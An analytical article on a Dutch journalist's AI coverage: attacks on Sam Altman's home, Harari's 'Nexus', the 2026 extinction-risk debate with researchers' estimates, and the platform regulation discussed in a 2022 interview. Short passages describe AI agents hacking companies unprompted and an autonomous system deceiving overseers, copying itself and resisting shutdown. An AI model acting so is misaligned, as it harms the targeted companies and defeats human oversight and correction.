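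The Dutch headline puts both incidents in the plural, although Fortune describes one Molotov cocktail and one shooting. It also presents them as expressions of the same feeling. The authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 16 April it was still unclear whether the suspects in the shooting had targeted Altman, so the shooting may have had nothing to do with AI.

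Even the first attack is poor evidence of public opinion. About 270 million adults live in the United States, so if one in a hundred million were willing to firebomb an executive's house, there would be two or three such people. That would be true whether a fifth of the other adults disliked AI or two thirds did. A survey can show which share is closer to the truth.

Moreno-Gama's motive also differs from the more common complaints about AI. His manifesto warned of extinction, while Fortune describes the wider hostility to AI as broad but less extreme. Someone who resents AI because of a lost job or a new data centre doesn't necessarily believe it will kill everyone. *Een molotovcocktail voor Sam Altman (OpenAI), geld zonder werk*, a Dutch-language opinion piece from 21news, treats the attack as the deed of a loner but also as a symptom, then turns to Amodei's jobs forecast and the unelected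 billionaires who control the technology. Those subjects are serious, but a manifesto about extinction is a poor way to introduce them.

Reactions to the attack are somewhat more informative, since many more people took part. Fortune (2026) found that comments on Instagram and TikTok mostly cheered the attacker on, while older commentators mostly expressed sympathy for Altman. This is evidence that more than one or two people openly approved of the violence. It doesn't show how common such approval is, because people choose whether to comment on a news item and the platforms tend to display whatever gets the most response.

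A series of attacks would be better evidence of a change. In April Axios saw no clear trend of AI-related violence. Two months later, in *A Silent Escalation*, the extremism researcher Lubrano (2026) grouped the attack on Altman's house with attacks on data centres, but noted that violence against technology has existed for decades. He warned that such attacks should not lead people to treat legitimate concerns about technology as a security problem.

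Some commentators online blamed "AI doomers", people who worry that AI could cause human extinction, for the attack on Sam Altman. Duffy reported for CNN in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that mainstream AI safety groups quickly distanced themselves from it. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it would be wrong to blame the safety community. But he accepted that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, and he wanted a continuous effort to prevent radicalisation.

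The same difficulty applies to the heads of the AI companies, who make some of those arguments to a much larger audience. Some commentators blamed Altman himself for stoking fear with apocalyptic talk about jobs. Altman wrote after the attack that he empathised with people who oppose technology, that technology "isn't always good for everyone", and that everyone should de-escalate.

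## Existential risk and regulation in his articles and reviews

On 4 October 2024, de Volkskrant published Verhagen's review of *Nexus*, a history of information networks by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. The headline translates roughly as "Yuval Noah Harari speaks like an oracle about AI in 'Nexus', and he regularly overreaches". The Dutch verb for "overreaches", *zich vertillen*, means to hurt yourself by lifting something too heavy. Only the headline, byline and date are public, so it is unclear which of Harari's claims Verhagen considered overreaching, or whether he objected more to the history or to the forecasts.

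### Harari's argument about AI

Harari begins with information in general, rejecting the common assumption that more of it brings people closer to the truth and so makes them wiser. In a passage quoted in *Nexus*, an admiring review in the American magazine Kirkus Reviews, he writes that "most information is not an attempt to represent reality". In his view, it ties people and things together, and lies and fantasies can do that as well as facts. A holy book can unite millions of strangers whether or not its stories are accurate. During the early modern witch-hunts, printing presses spread manuals for finding witches as efficiently as they spread science.

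People made the decisions in all these older networks. A printing press can't choose which book to print, and a radio can't write a speech. Harari argues that AI is different because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself, which makes it a member of the network, like an editor or an official. It can do this without being conscious, as long as it pursues a goal.

One of Harari's main examples is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company had given its algorithms the goal of keeping users active on the site. Outrage did this well, so the algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, although nobody at Facebook had told them to. Harari fears the same pattern in governments and banks, where AI may increasingly decide who gets a loan or who goes to prison. He thinks that institutions stay healthy only if they can find and correct their own mistakes, and that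 people will struggle to correct decisions they can't understand. *Review of "Nexus"* (Konch, 2025) describes the book as leading up to a critique of algorithmic governance.

The Myanmar example supports a modest version of the argument. An algorithm far less capable than a superintelligence did damage, and no person selected the hateful posts. But Facebook chose the algorithm's goal and could have changed it, so the example also fits Bert Hubert's view that people are responsible for what they let machines do. The AI agents that hacked companies without specific instructions in the summer of 2026 match Harari's description better, but they appeared almost two years after Verhagen's review.

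Penguin Random House's description of *Nexus* makes a much bigger claim, presenting AI as an information network "that threatens to annihilate us". A harmful algorithm threatens humanity as a whole only if people can't switch it off or replace it, and that needs a separate argument. The history of witch-hunts and holy books can't provide that argument, because people ran those networks. The more Harari insists that AI is unlike every earlier technology, the less he can use history to predict where it will lead. A reviewer could fairly call that overreaching, though whether Verhagen did is unknown.

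### Warnings from researchers

It is also unclear whether Verhagen has written about the researchers who warn of extinction, as opposed to the company heads who do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. No signed article by Verhagen about either text, or about the renewed debate in September 2026, is freely available.

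That debate was difficult for reporters to explain because much of it consisted of percentages. It began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

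Axios lists several estimates besides Hubinger's, but they concern different questions. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% is for AI causing human extinction, with no deadline. Dario Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, gave no percentage. He expects humanity to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and he thinks most people could then die. Someone could agree with him and still consider extinction unlikely if they expect researchers to solve alignment first or governments to stop the labs. A newspaper that prints these estimates in a row, as if they came from one poll, will mislead its readers.

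Nobody has built a superintelligence before, so none of the figures comes from counting past cases. Axios explains that a researcher who says 10% may mostly be expressing enormous uncertainty about the technology, but people outside the labs hear the number as a safety warning. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

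The comparison is unfair in one way, because Boeing can test its parts and count its flights, while Hubinger has to rely on judgement. But most people would still get off the plane if the head of safety explained that the 10% was only a guess. The true risk could as easily be higher as lower.

Many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The fear marketing explanation doesn't fit well with what he wrote, because admitting that a plan is missing is poor advertising for a company that presents itself as careful.

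The researchers also use the word "doom" for several different fears. People might use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. An autonomous system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Or AI might start improving itself faster than anyone can follow. These dangers call for different laws. The American senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. An enforceable ban would address runaway self-improvement, but it would do little to stop a terrorist from using a weaker model that is already on sale.

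### Repairing the internet

Verhagen's article of 20 August 2022 shows more clearly how he reports an argument about regulation, although its subject is platforms and personal data. Verhagen visits Geert Lovink in an Amsterdam study filled with books on the internet and its critics. He picks out *The Net Delusion* (2011) by Evgeny Morozov, who warned about social media and technology companies when almost everyone else was enthusiastic. In his own voice, Verhagen adds that the problems have only grown since then, mentioning disinformation, addictive apps and companies that grab data.

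Lovink's new book is *Stuck on the Platform*. Rudy van Belkom, who directs a Dutch foundation that studies the future of technology, has written *Alive and Clicking* because he believes democracy depends on a democratic internet. Both books came out during a wave of optimism about "Web3", a proposed new version of the web. Its supporters want to store data in a blockchain, a digital logbook kept by many computers, so that no single company controls it. Verhagen had encountered this optimism at a technology festival in Zaandam that June and on the cover of the American magazine Wired, which promised a new internet that was "100% Less Evil".

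He gives a somewhat ironic summary of the history behind it, which he says everyone seems to agree on. Tim Berners-Lee invented a web that gave everyone access to all information. Then came Web 2.0, when large companies gave people a place to publish and took their data. Berners-Lee told the festival that he had not seen this coming at all. His new company aims to let people keep their personal data in their own digital vault.

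Lovink and van Belkom don't regard Web3 or the vault as a miracle cure. Verhagen doesn't report their reasons, but he gives a good one a few lines later. People stay with the big apps because the apps are convenient and addictive, and because their friends use them. A vault protects people's data but doesn't change any of this.

#### Wiser citizens and politicians

The article discusses three remedies, starting with education. Lovink, who has given up on repairing the web through individual behaviour, suggests only that switching off notifications may help a little. Van Belkom blames disinformation partly on human nature, so he wants schools to teach *menswijsheid*, an understanding of people, more than the usual media literacy. Teaching people about their own biases is sensible, but knowing about a bias often isn't enough to overcome it, and an algorithm that rewards outrage will still affect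 people who have had the lesson.

Van Belkom thinks young people handle technology better than adults suppose, but that politicians fall short. He points out that the last online voting guide contained no statements about technology and that the parties' programmes hardly mentioned it. The article's more serious example is a bill that the lower house passed on the day a parliamentary committee presented its report on the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The bill gave public bodies and private companies very wide powers to share citizens' personal data. Van Belkom wonders whether the politicians lacked a moral compass, which would be worse than a lack of interest.

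This example follows van Belkom's remarks without a quotation or an attribution, so it is hard to tell whether van Belkom or Verhagen chose it. It is memorable, but it doesn't show that members of parliament weren't paying attention. The bill was meant to help authorities fight fraud and organised crime, and some members may have weighed privacy against that and disagreed with van Belkom. The article also leaves out that the bill still needed the upper house's approval.

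#### The DMA and messages between apps

Van Belkom told de Volkskrant (2022) that companies this powerful need firm regulation. He is most interested in a rule in the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that limits how the largest platforms may use their power. The rule requires interoperability, meaning that different services must be able to work together. He calls it absurd that someone on WhatsApp can't message someone on Signal, a smaller app known for protecting privacy. He argues that if companies had to make this possible, more people would dare to use Signal, and regulation would lead to innovation.

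The reasoning is good, because a messaging app is of little use to someone whose friends all use another one, so a better newcomer can fail just because it is new. Interoperability removes that obstacle by letting one person switch without persuading everyone else to switch. It deals directly with one of the causes Verhagen had identified, users' friends, but does nothing about addiction.

Signal was a poor example. The DMA requires WhatsApp to connect with another service only if that service asks, and Signal said in 2024 that it didn't want to, because its privacy standards would suffer. When WhatsApp began exchanging messages with outside services in Europe in late 2025, its first partners were the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket. Van Belkom was right that the law could force WhatsApp to cooperate, but neither he nor Verhagen considered that Signal might refuse because of the privacy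 standards that attract its users.

Lovink is less impressed by the new rules. He says they all respond to Web 2.0, a development that began in 2003, while the danger now comes mainly from China. Many of the drones and smart cameras in use are Chinese, "so the images go to China". This doesn't follow, because whether a Chinese camera sends its images to China depends on its software and on where its owner stores the recordings. Verhagen prints the claim without questioning it or citing a second source, although it is the most alarming claim in the article and the easiest to check.

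#### Who owns the street

The last remedy is to stop technology companies from designing public space. Van Belkom says that Facebook may have a shop, but not the whole street. Verhagen clearly takes a side when he explains the comparison in his own words. He writes that people behave on social media as if they were in a public place, but that companies own it, guard the entrance and set the rules, and are anything but neutral.

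Van Belkom concludes that the internet's infrastructure should be neutral. Lovink wants to go further and change every layer of the internet, from undersea cables to apps. He proposes dismantling the big companies' data centres, supporting alternative platforms and building the internet as public infrastructure. De Volkskrant describes this programme in a single sentence, without estimating its cost or saying who would run it. Neutrality is also much easier to define for a cable than for an app, because a cable can carry all traffic on equal terms, while a social media feed has to rank messages, even under public ownership.

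Both men doubt that fundamental innovation will come from the existing giants. Van Belkom says the companies have no interest in making themselves superfluous. Lovink fears that innovation could stop altogether. He asks why Google or Facebook would still bother if they had no competition left. ChatGPT, released three months later, partly confirmed their view because it came from a newcomer, though one with Microsoft funding. Google then added chatbot answers to its own search engine. Lovink was probably right that companies innovate under pressure, but he underestimated how soon that pressure would come.

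Near the end, Lovink takes up Morozov's idea that the internet adapts to the world, not the other way round. Covid made video meetings normal, and Russia and China have walled off their networks. If that is right, laws are a more promising remedy than better apps, because laws can change the internet from outside.

According to the article's introduction, "there is hope for change". Van Belkom calls himself hopeful but not optimistic, because an optimist would expect things to come right by themselves. When Verhagen asks Lovink whether he is hopeful too, Lovink is silent for a long time, then says he would rather speak of urgency, and that without urgency there is no hope anyway.

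### The AI Act

None of Verhagen's signed coverage of the AI Act is freely available. Lovink's complaint that laws arrive late partly applies to the act, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They have already revised it through the European Parliament and Council's *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2026), a regulation meant to make the act simpler to apply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and fine companies that make such models for breaking them.
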